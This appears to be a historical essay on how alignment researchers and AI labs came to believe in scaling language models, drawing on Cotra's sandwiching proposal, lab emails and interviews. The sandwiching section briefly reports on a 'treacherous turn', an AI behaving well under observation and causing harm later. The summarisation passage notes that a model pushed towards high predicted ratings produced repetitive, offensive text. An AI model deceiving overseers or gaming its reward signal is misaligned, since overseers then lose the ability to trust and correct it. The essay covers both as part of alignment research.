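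By early 2022, *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, a sceptical post discussed below, said MIRI had shifted towards aligning transformers because of OpenAI's work. The strategy statement doesn't support that account for 2020. If MIRI did shift, it did so later and without much optimism. In Malo (2024), *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI's new chief executive wrote that alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction.

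### Practising on GPT-3

In March 2021, Cotra (2021), *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed projects in which researchers would practise aligning models that already knew more than some people about some subject. One example was medical advice. GPT-3 had been trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, and could probably give better advice than strangers on Reddit. But its training had taught it to continue a text as a random internet user might, so it would not reliably give a sick person the best answer it could.

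Fixing this raises a small version of the problem that a superintelligent AI would pose, because the people training the model know less than it does and may not recognise its best answer. Christiano's team at OpenAI had already done something similar, training a language model to summarise Reddit posts by having people judge its summaries. The results were better than the summaries that the posts' own writers had supplied. The team also found that pushing the model too hard towards high predicted ratings made it produce repetitive and offensive text. But the judges could still tell which summaries were good, so the experiment did not test what happens when they can't.

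Cotra suggested creating that situation artificially, with a method she called "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. For a model that writes computer code, it would work like this:

1. Expert programmers train the model to solve simple puzzles, using their own examples and judgements. This shows how well it can do.
2. Researchers start again with a group who cannot program.
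3. The researchers give this group every kind of help except the experts' knowledge. For example, another model might explain technical terms, or several people might each check a small part of the problem.
4. If the non-programmers' version of the model performs as well as the experts' version, the method has worked.

The experts provide an answer key, but nobody will have one for a model that is better than everyone. Cotra hoped that a method which worked for several subjects, and for groups with different levels of skill, would keep working just beyond the best human level. This is the weakest step in her argument. She said she was very unsure how relevant the research would be to a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well during training because it is being watched and causes harm later. She thought milder forms of this deception would probably appear earlier, and that researchers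 used to large models would be better able to notice them.

Her practical case was stronger. Theoretical alignment research needed a rare kind of taste, and newcomers struggled to get feedback. She thought a good software engineer could retrain in 6 to 12 months and contribute to projects on existing models. Funders could judge the results more easily, and each new model would create more work.

Cotra also described what other researchers thought of the idea:

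| Researcher | View of the proposal, as Cotra understood it |
|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Among the best kinds of alignment work that many people could do, though he thought theory was a better use of his own time |
| Researchers who mostly worked on large neural networks | The most enthusiastic. They were more likely to consider it the best work they personally could do |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Cautiously optimistic compared with his view of other work outside MIRI, but he put more emphasis on understanding a model's answers |
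| Rohin Shah of DeepMind | A reasonably good default, though he thought his own research was better |

Shah, who also wrote the weekly Alignment Newsletter, led that month's issue *The case for practicing alignment work on GPT-3* with the proposal. One commenter on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* thought that ordinary business already showed how hard sandwiching was. The commenter argued that a lawyer who knows contracts and a client who knows what they want usually write a worse contract together than a client who is also a lawyer, and that people had not solved this problem in centuries. Cotra agreed that sandwiching might need new ideas, and thought that attempting it might produce them.

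Another commenter wrote that the proposal was "similar to what we're doing at OpenAI", largely because of Christiano's influence. Someone else asked why Open Philanthropy was uncertain about funding work that already seemed standard. Cotra answered that other kinds of alignment research had so far received far more time and money. She had begun her post by saying that she was not speaking for her employer, which was not taking applications on the subject. By October 2021 Open Philanthropy was inviting proposals for alignment projects that used deep learning, including work on human feedback and interpretability.

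### New places to work

Redwood Research, a new alignment organisation, answered questions on the EA Forum that same October and described its work as "applied alignment research". Its leaders included Buck Shlegeris, who while at MIRI had persuaded Leahy not to release his copy of GPT-2. In one of its first projects, Redwood tried to stop a language model from ever continuing a story in a way that injured a character. This was a test case for learning how to make a model avoid a particular kind of failure completely.

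A much larger change came in 2021, when Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI at the end of 2020, founded Anthropic with several colleagues, including Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had measured the scaling curves with him. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* said that the founders had all worried about what the scaling laws might imply, though this was hearsay from an outsider. If it is accurate, the founders did not need a forum essay to tell them about scaling, because they had written the papers that the essays discussed.

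### The essays or the model?

Much of this shift had begun before anyone on LessWrong argued about GPT-3. Christiano proposed prosaic alignment in 2016, Cotra began her report a year before GPT-3 appeared, and the summarisation project came from inside OpenAI. According to Cotra, more people had not already worked on such problems because researchers had no access until about 2019 to models that could beat people at tasks without a clear right answer, and most alignment agendas were older than that. An essay could not have made this research possible before such models were available.

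Public argument seems to have mattered more for individuals outside these organisations, such as Jones, who read Branwen's newsletter, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds. Hatfield-Dodds wrote on LessWrong in July 2021 that prosaic alignment "might be the only kind we get" and that the deadline might be very early. He later said this concern had led him to join Anthropic instead of finishing his doctorate.

In April 2021, Jones said he knew of nobody else who had changed career over GPT-3. This is good evidence against an early rush of converts, but weaker evidence about the whole period, because it covers only his acquaintances and predates most of the new jobs. A month earlier, Cotra had called the small number of organisations offering such roles a big bottleneck, so people who were persuaded in 2020 might have had no such job to move to until 2021.

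*How I'm thinking about GPT-N* describes opinion by early 2022. Its writer had not seen a detailed defense of the idea that a scaled-up transformer with a few additions could threaten human existence, but thought the idea was "in the water" among safety researchers. The post lists several people who took it seriously. Leahy had suggested that a large enough language model could give a simple reinforcement-learning agent the world knowledge it needed to do dangerous things quickly. Yudkowsky had told the writer that a future GPT plus "a few other things" might be enough.

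The writer thought safety researchers were now putting too much into transformers. The writer believed these models mainly interpolate, filling gaps between examples they have seen, and rarely find general rules. GPT-3 scored only 35 per cent on conceptual physics questions where guessing would give 25. Small networks trained on over a million examples of the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die by fixed rules, usually failed to learn the rules, though they were large enough to represent them exactly. The writer expected a completely different design to replace transformers soon and doubted that much of the alignment work would transfer.

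The Game of Life result also supports the other side, because networks with many more parameters than they needed did learn. One commenter objected that these models see far too few examples to interpolate between them in any ordinary sense. If they interpolate in some more abstract, learned space, it isn't clear that this limits them much. The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad results count against the prediction that such systems could not apply abstract rules. The warning about concentrating a whole field on one design was still reasonable, and it makes the same point as the thought experiment about 2010.

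### The same news recruits builders

Persuading researchers that language models matter may also persuade them to build larger ones. Jones and Hatfield-Dodds both joined a company that trains such models. The work Cotra recommended also increases demand for larger models, since she expected them to make better experiments possible. She tried to separate alignment work from scaling by excluding any project that made a model bigger, such as training GPT-4.

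She also considered whether her proposal would attract investment in AI by showing how useful existing models could be. She estimated that the world spent about a hundred times as much on AI as on the kind of alignment research she proposed, so an extra dollar for that research would have to attract about $100 of other AI spending to speed up AI by the same proportion as the research. She thought this unlikely because investors were already excited. She was also not sure that faster AI progress would be bad overall.

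A commenter replied that the dollars may not be equivalent. Alignment researchers think about AGI more than most people in the industry do, so their work may be closer to AGI and could matter more than its share of spending suggests. The calculation also assumes that one extra per cent of alignment progress offsets one extra per cent of AI progress, which would be false if alignment is much harder.

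Later events made the estimate look optimistic. OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released in November 2022, with human feedback, the technique Christiano's team had used for summaries. Many things contributed to the investment that followed, including the size of the underlying model and public access to ChatGPT. But the feedback training did much to make the model easy to use, and researchers had developed it partly for safety.

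In 2021, Cotra thought exciting demonstrations were much more likely than written arguments to attract investment, so she worried more about her own proposal than about public discussion of timelines. On her view, a forum that wanted to avoid speeding up the labs should have worried less about essays on scaling and more about research that made the models useful.

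## 2022–2026: What insiders later said about who believed in scaling

In 2021 outsiders could only guess what had persuaded the labs to scale up, because they could not see executives' correspondence. Two lawsuits have since made some of it public. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. That case reached closing arguments in 2026, Drew reported in *AGI Is the Elephant in the Musk v. OpenAI Courtroom*. The US Department of Justice's antitrust case against Google revealed emails from Microsoft. Several insiders have also discussed those years in interviews.

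The emails are better evidence than the interviews because their writers did not know how things would turn out. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a review he posted in 2022 and annotated in 2025, Gwern Branwen recalled that many had scoffed at the GPT-3 paper, and that half a year later researchers "were scrambling to pontificate about how they had predicted it all along".

The emails are also a biased record, because they came out during a dispute about who had wanted to control OpenAI and many passages are redacted. They can show that somebody held a belief on a given date, but the absence of a topic proves little.

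### OpenAI's emails on compute

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a LessWrong compilation, collects emails from Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman co-founded OpenAI, and Andrej Karpathy worked there before moving to Musk's car company, Tesla.

| Date | Writer | View of compute |
|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | Sutskever | Large clusters help, but matter less than ideas from top people |
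| June 2017 | Sutskever | "95% of progress" comes from running big experiments quickly |
| July 2017 | Sutskever | AGI might take less than $10 billion of hardware, but several key ideas are missing |
| January 2018 | Brockman | OpenAI must build its own AI chips and a massive data centre within three years |
| January 2018 | Karpathy | Compute is probably necessary for AGI and possibly sufficient |
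| December 2018 | Musk | OpenAI needs billions of dollars a year immediately, or should "forget it" |
| March 2019 | Altman, in a draft of a public post | OpenAI will have to raise many billions for cloud computing |

Sutskever changed his mind within about sixteen months. In 2016 he thought nobody could build AI because the necessary ideas were missing. He thought computers might also be too slow, but he saw no way to tell. By July 2017 he was writing that the simplest idea in the field, neural networks, had been right all along and had only lacked modern hardware.

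Sutskever gave the reason in his June email. A large cluster used to let a lab run many experiments at once but not a larger one, so a university could still compete with Google. Engineers had now learned to combine hundreds of chips on one experiment, which could be a hundred times bigger than before and take no longer. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 was already using more than a thousand processor cores per experiment to learn a simplified one-against-one version of the game. Sutskever expected the full game to need experiments at least ten times larger, and he asked for ten times as many GPUs within two months.

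OpenAI (2024) published these emails in full and traced its need for billions of dollars to what it learned from Dota. An earlier OpenAI post said the company realised it needed this much money in "early 2017". The emails roughly support that account, though the surviving estimate of the total cost is from July.

Sutskever's reasoning in 2017 resembled the weak scaling hypothesis that Branwen later attributed to DeepMind, in which compute mainly helps people search for algorithms, and was not yet the strong version. He believed that breakthroughs came from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of their ideas when they wait longer for results, so faster hardware would let them discover more. He compared this to physics, where cleverness can't make up for a particle accelerator that is too small. He still listed abilities that nobody knew how to produce,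 such as curiosity and using what a system knows about one thing to learn another, and he expected researchers to find the right algorithms once they had the hardware. OpenAI's and DeepMind's beliefs may have been closer in 2017 than Branwen's contrast suggests.

Neither email proposes training a very large model to predict text. Sutskever's preferred route to AGI was self-play, in which programs improve by competing against copies of themselves. Altman's December 2018 update to Musk covered Dota and robot hands before language. He hoped that within a year OpenAI could generate short stories and build a good dialogue bot. OpenAI announced GPT-2 two months later. Its leaders evidently believed in compute well before they settled on language models as the best use for it.

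They were also too optimistic. In July 2017 Sutskever predicted that within three years robotics would be completely solved, AI would prove a long-standing theorem and consistently win programming competitions, and chatbots would be convincing. Only the chatbots were close by July 2020. He also wrote that by the end of August OpenAI would completely solve the problem of adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a network. Branwen guessed in 2022 that sufficiently large models would solve it, and noted in 2025 that this was still unproven. Andy Jones was likewise right about the importance of compute but badly wrong about the timetable.

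OpenAI's founders were already sharing their belief with potential investors two and a half years before the argument on LessWrong, because OpenAI needed money. In January 2018, Brockman told Musk that he and Sutskever could convince "reputable people" that AGI might really arrive within ten years, and that those people had a very large appetite for investing. In March 2019, Altman sent Musk a draft of a public announcement that gave the rapid growth of spending on compute as the reason for creating a company that could take investment.

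### "Helping them out 'for free'"

Karpathy's January 2018 email comes closest to the scaling hypothesis. He thought compute, data and infrastructure drove progress in AI, and that the core algorithms had barely changed since the 1990s. He also thought a new algorithm was "inert" without scale, and that anyone could quickly copy one from a published paper.

Karpathy concluded that OpenAI's openness might be harmful. DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting compute, which its parent company could easily afford. OpenAI could not match Google's budget, so if it kept publishing, it might be "making things worse and helping them out 'for free'". Musk forwarded Karpathy's email to Sutskever and Brockman, called him "exactly right", and argued that only Tesla's money could give OpenAI even a small chance against Google.

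A reader made nearly the same objection to Branwen's comment in July 2020, but this one came much earlier and from inside the industry. It depends on Google noticing a published advance and scaling it up. DeepMind did that with GPT-3, copying its settings within six months. Google Brain was slower, although it had invented the transformer and had the hardware, so its rivals in 2018 probably overestimated how quickly it would act on an idea.

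Brockman wanted OpenAI to avoid "a down-to-the-wire race", and wrote that it does not matter who wins if everyone dies. But OpenAI was founded partly because of a race. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". That email supports a view Alexander Berger attributed to Michael Nielsen, that worry about AI helped to create OpenAI. It also shows that such a race depends little on a technical claim about scaling, because Altman proposed the project when Sutskever, by his own later account, would have said that the key ideas were missing.

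### Microsoft discovers it is behind

On 12 June 2019 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed its chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its co-founder Bill Gates about OpenAI. The email, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), contains the clearest surviving example of an executive changing his mind about scale. Quartz reported that it became public, heavily redacted, through the Justice Department's case.

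Scott admitted that he had been wrong to be "highly dismissive" of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they competed over game-playing programs. He began to take them seriously when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft could not easily reproduce. He became "very, very worried" after examining the gap between Google and Microsoft in training models.

Scott's main evidence was Google's BERT-Large, which had 340 million parameters. Microsoft had the design, but took about six months to train its own copy because its infrastructure was inadequate. Google had already had the model for at least six months before that, so it had about a year to put BERT into products and start on larger models. Scott saw the results in Google's search engine, which had improved by 10 percentage points on one measure of question answering, and in Gmail's automatic completion,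 which he said was "getting scarily good". He thought Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning, and that even with more resources its small teams would need time to learn how to scale up.

Nadella replied the same day that the email explained "why I want us to do this", and copied in Amy Hood, the chief financial officer. Confino (2024), in *Fortune*, wrote that the exchange ultimately kick-started Microsoft's investment in AI, but that may overstate its effect. Altman had told Musk in December 2018 that he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft. Nadella's reply also reads as though he already favoured the plan and was glad to have the argument for it in writing.

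Jones had said in 2020 that any technology executive could wonder why a competitor had a capability his own company lacked. Scott had wondered this a year earlier. Unlike the carmakers in the other commenter's comparison, he acted on it, and Microsoft announced a 17-billion-parameter model eight months later. He was worried about a rival's working product, and losing ground in search was reason enough to spend. He did not argue that larger models would lead to general intelligence.

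The email also shows how hard it was to copy a published model. Branwen had written that competitors could replicate OpenAI's work relatively easily, though he warned about tweaking. In 2019 one of the world's largest technology companies took six months to copy a model less than a quarter the size of GPT-2. An outsider who persuaded such a company to scale up would have sped up its first large model by less than the date of persuasion suggests, because the company still had to build the infrastructure.

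### What Amodei remembers

Dario Amodei's best-known evidence of early belief is a note called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he described from memory in Dwarkesh Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview from 2026. He said that the note dismissed most clever new techniques as unimportant and listed, he thought, seven things that mattered:

1. the amount of raw compute
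2. the quantity of data
3. the quality of the data, which should cover a broad range of material
4. the length of training
5. a training goal that can keep improving the model at any scale, such as predicting text or earning rewards
6. and 7. methods of keeping the arithmetic numerically stable, so that training does not break down

He said the note covered AI in general, including robotics and game-playing programs as well as language models. The list already contained much of Branwen's strong hypothesis, which also combined scale with varied data and simple training methods.

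The date of the note is uncertain. Amodei placed the hypothesis in 2017, and said that Rich Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson", published in March 2019, came a couple of years after the note. But he also said that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote it, and OpenAI released GPT-1 in 2018. Both dates are before GPT-2. Readers would need the note itself to know exactly what he predicted, because he summarized it after eight years in which events mostly supported his view.

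Amodei says that when he first saw the scaling results in 2019, he thought scaling was "a 50/50 thing", though much more likely to work than other people believed. This too is a recollection, but people who adjust their memories usually make themselves sound more certain. Anthropic has similarly written that in 2019 its future founders thought logical reasoning, long-term memory or learning from several kinds of data might each be a "wall". Both accounts fit the cautious wording of the GPT-3 paper. Branwen had credited OpenAI with "the courage of their convictions", but if Amodei's memory is right, one of its most committed believers thought the odds were even. Even at those odds, the model's cost of about $5 million was a small price for the chance it offered.

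Amodei also said he was impressed that GPT-2's abilities began to generalise when OpenAI trained it on a wide range of web pages. GPT-1 had learned from a narrow collection of fiction, and getting better at predicting that text did not help it much with other kinds. He remembered giving GPT-2 a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, in effect performing a crude statistical regression that nobody had taught it.

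At an event held by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Amodei said that he and the colleagues who later founded Anthropic were "among the first" to recognise scaling laws, in 2019 and 2020. They were the first to publish them for transformers. But Baidu, his former employer, had measured similar curves earlier, so his claim is more accurate about how strongly his group believed in scaling than about how early it recognised the laws.

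Patel told Amodei that Sutton, whom he had interviewed in 2025, did not share the enthusiasm for language models. In Patel's paraphrase, Sutton objected that a system with the core of human learning would need neither billions of dollars of data and compute nor specially built exercises to learn to use a spreadsheet. Sutton wrote "The Bitter Lesson", which readers often take as support for scaling up language models. His view in 2025 suggests that a senior researcher could believe firmly in computation and still think the labs were scaling the wrong thing.

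### Was Google unconvinced, or unable to act?

Much less has come out about Google. Shazeer (2025) is a set of slides by Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, for the computer-chip conference Hot Chips. The slides explain how to split a transformer's arithmetic across a grid of processors, then skip forward to 2025 under the heading "I Told You So", above a list of work that includes T5 and the chatbot Meena. The heading suggests that he felt he had been right early, but it does not show whom he told or what he predicted. Journalists have reported that Shazeer wrote an internal memo about Meena, which would be better evidence because he wrote it at the time.

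In February 2025 Patel interviewed Shazeer and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and one chapter of the interview was on "LLMs in 2007". Google's interest in large language models therefore goes back to thirteen years before GPT-3. But a company can be interested in large models for translation or search without believing that enough scale produces general intelligence, and Branwen's diagnosis of Google Brain depended on that difference.

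Commentators have explained Google's behaviour in two ways. Branwen gave one explanation in his 2022 comment, where he judged that DeepMind and Google Brain had both moved towards scaling. He wrote that both labs had enthusiastic believers on staff and that the bigger problem by then was probably organisational. In his view, neither lab seemed able to release public products, and researchers kept leaving for start-ups where they could do so.

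He added that he had not really expected otherwise, since impressive results had kept coming after GPT-3. But in July 2020 he had written that rivals were too set in their ways to try to overtake OpenAI until it was too late. He may have gradually revised his expectations, but the remark shows how easily even a careful forecaster can forget his own predictions.

The other explanation is that scaling remained a neglected truth until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A LessWrong writer argued soon afterwards that the proof had been public for years, but that only ChatGPT had convinced Facebook's researchers, who were now holding internal meetings to sound the alarm. The writer added that DeepMind had also believed AGI would need many fundamental advances. Branwen wrote in 2022 that believers in scaling were still a minority among deep-learning researchers, and that many of the rest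 were extremely hostile to it.

Google trained Gopher, LaMDA and PaLM before ChatGPT, which is evidence against the second explanation, at least for Google's research labs. It would not have built these models if nobody with a budget had believed in scaling. PaLM, announced in 2022, was a dense model with 540 billion parameters. The first explanation also needs a qualification, because not all of Google's researchers were convinced by 2020. Google Brain worked mainly on sparse models that year.

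The evidence suggests that Google made two separate decisions. Its research managers decided between 2020 and 2022, after GPT-3 and the scaling laws, to train large dense models. Its top executives decided to reorganise the company around such models only after ChatGPT. According to Branwen's notes of 2025, the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then ordered Google Brain and DeepMind to merge and told DeepMind to concentrate on a ChatGPT competitor, which became Gemini. Branwen says this ended DeepMind's work on Gato, a single model trained on hundreds of tasks, including chatting, playing games and controlling a robot arm. For Facebook, the second explanation fits better, since its chief AI scientist was still scoffing at the scaling hypothesis in 2022.

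### Branwen's "most important wrong prediction"

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen predicted that fear of bad publicity would stop the largest companies from giving users direct access to their models. The companies would instead use the models behind the scenes, for example to rank search results, and the striking applications would come from start-ups. In 2025 he called this his "most important wrong prediction". He wrote that ChatGPT had caused a "Sputnik moment" in which the large companies panicked and dropped their restraint.

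He did not blame himself for missing it, because he thought nobody inside or outside OpenAI had foreseen the reaction. ChatGPT was a somewhat improved version of a model that OpenAI already offered, with a more convenient web page. He acknowledged that the same shock might otherwise have come later, with GPT-4 or a rival's chatbot.

The excuse is only partly convincing, because people had foreseen this kind of event even if nobody could have named the month. Cotra had expected exciting demonstrations to attract more investment than written arguments would, and Jones had thought that OpenAI's API mattered far more than Branwen's comment. Neither of them predicted that a change in how the public accessed a model would matter more than a large gain in its ability. If Branwen is right that it did, people who wanted to slow the race had been guarding the technical claim when it mattered more how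 much ordinary users would want the product, which OpenAI did not know either.

### Did an outside essay change a decision?

The emails contain one clear case of an essay reaching the people who ran a lab. In January 2016 someone whose name is redacted wrote to Musk that OpenAI's policy of openness was dangerous, and linked to Scott Alexander's post "Should AI Be Open?" on Slate Star Codex. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman, and Sutskever replied within the hour. In his summary, the post's concern was that AI might improve very suddenly and that a safe system might be harder to build than an unsafe one, in which case publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware.

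Sutskever largely accepted the point. As OpenAI got closer to building AI, he wrote, it would make sense "to start being less open", and it was fine not to share the science. He added that sharing everything was still the right policy in the short term because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". The exchange shows that in 2016 OpenAI's leaders read and discussed a rationalist blog post about publishing, so it is not far-fetched that they or their competitors read later posts about scaling. It doesn't show that the post changed their minds, since Sutskever may have thought this already.

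A commenter under the compilation of emails added that Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI, and had each met him at least once in 2015. Outside writing therefore plausibly played a part in the founding of OpenAI.

In these emails and in Amodei's interview, however, nobody credits an outside essay or forum post with a decision to buy more compute. Sutskever cited OpenAI's own experiments and advances in using many chips together, Scott cited Google's products, and Amodei cited what he had seen in the models. This is only moderate evidence that essays had no effect, because most of the OpenAI emails predate Branwen's essay and none was written at Google or DeepMind, the labs his comment described. An engineer who read the essay and then argued for a larger model would probably have cited GPT-3 in the budget request, and might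 not remember what first made the idea seem reasonable.

At least one advocate of silence gave up the position. The LessWrong writer who thought it had taken ChatGPT to convince Facebook had long considered it very unethical to do anything that risked persuading more people of the scaling hypothesis. The writer understood why others thought the secret was already obvious, or that OpenAI would reveal it anyway, but had hoped OpenAI would stop being so reckless. After ChatGPT, the writer concluded that an arms race had begun and that the companies would soon convince the remaining doubters, including governments. The writer had previously told people not to work on AI at all, but now favoured projects that might steer it in a good direction. Capabilities research at the leading labs still seemed wrong to the writer, because a single large advance could use up much of the remaining time.
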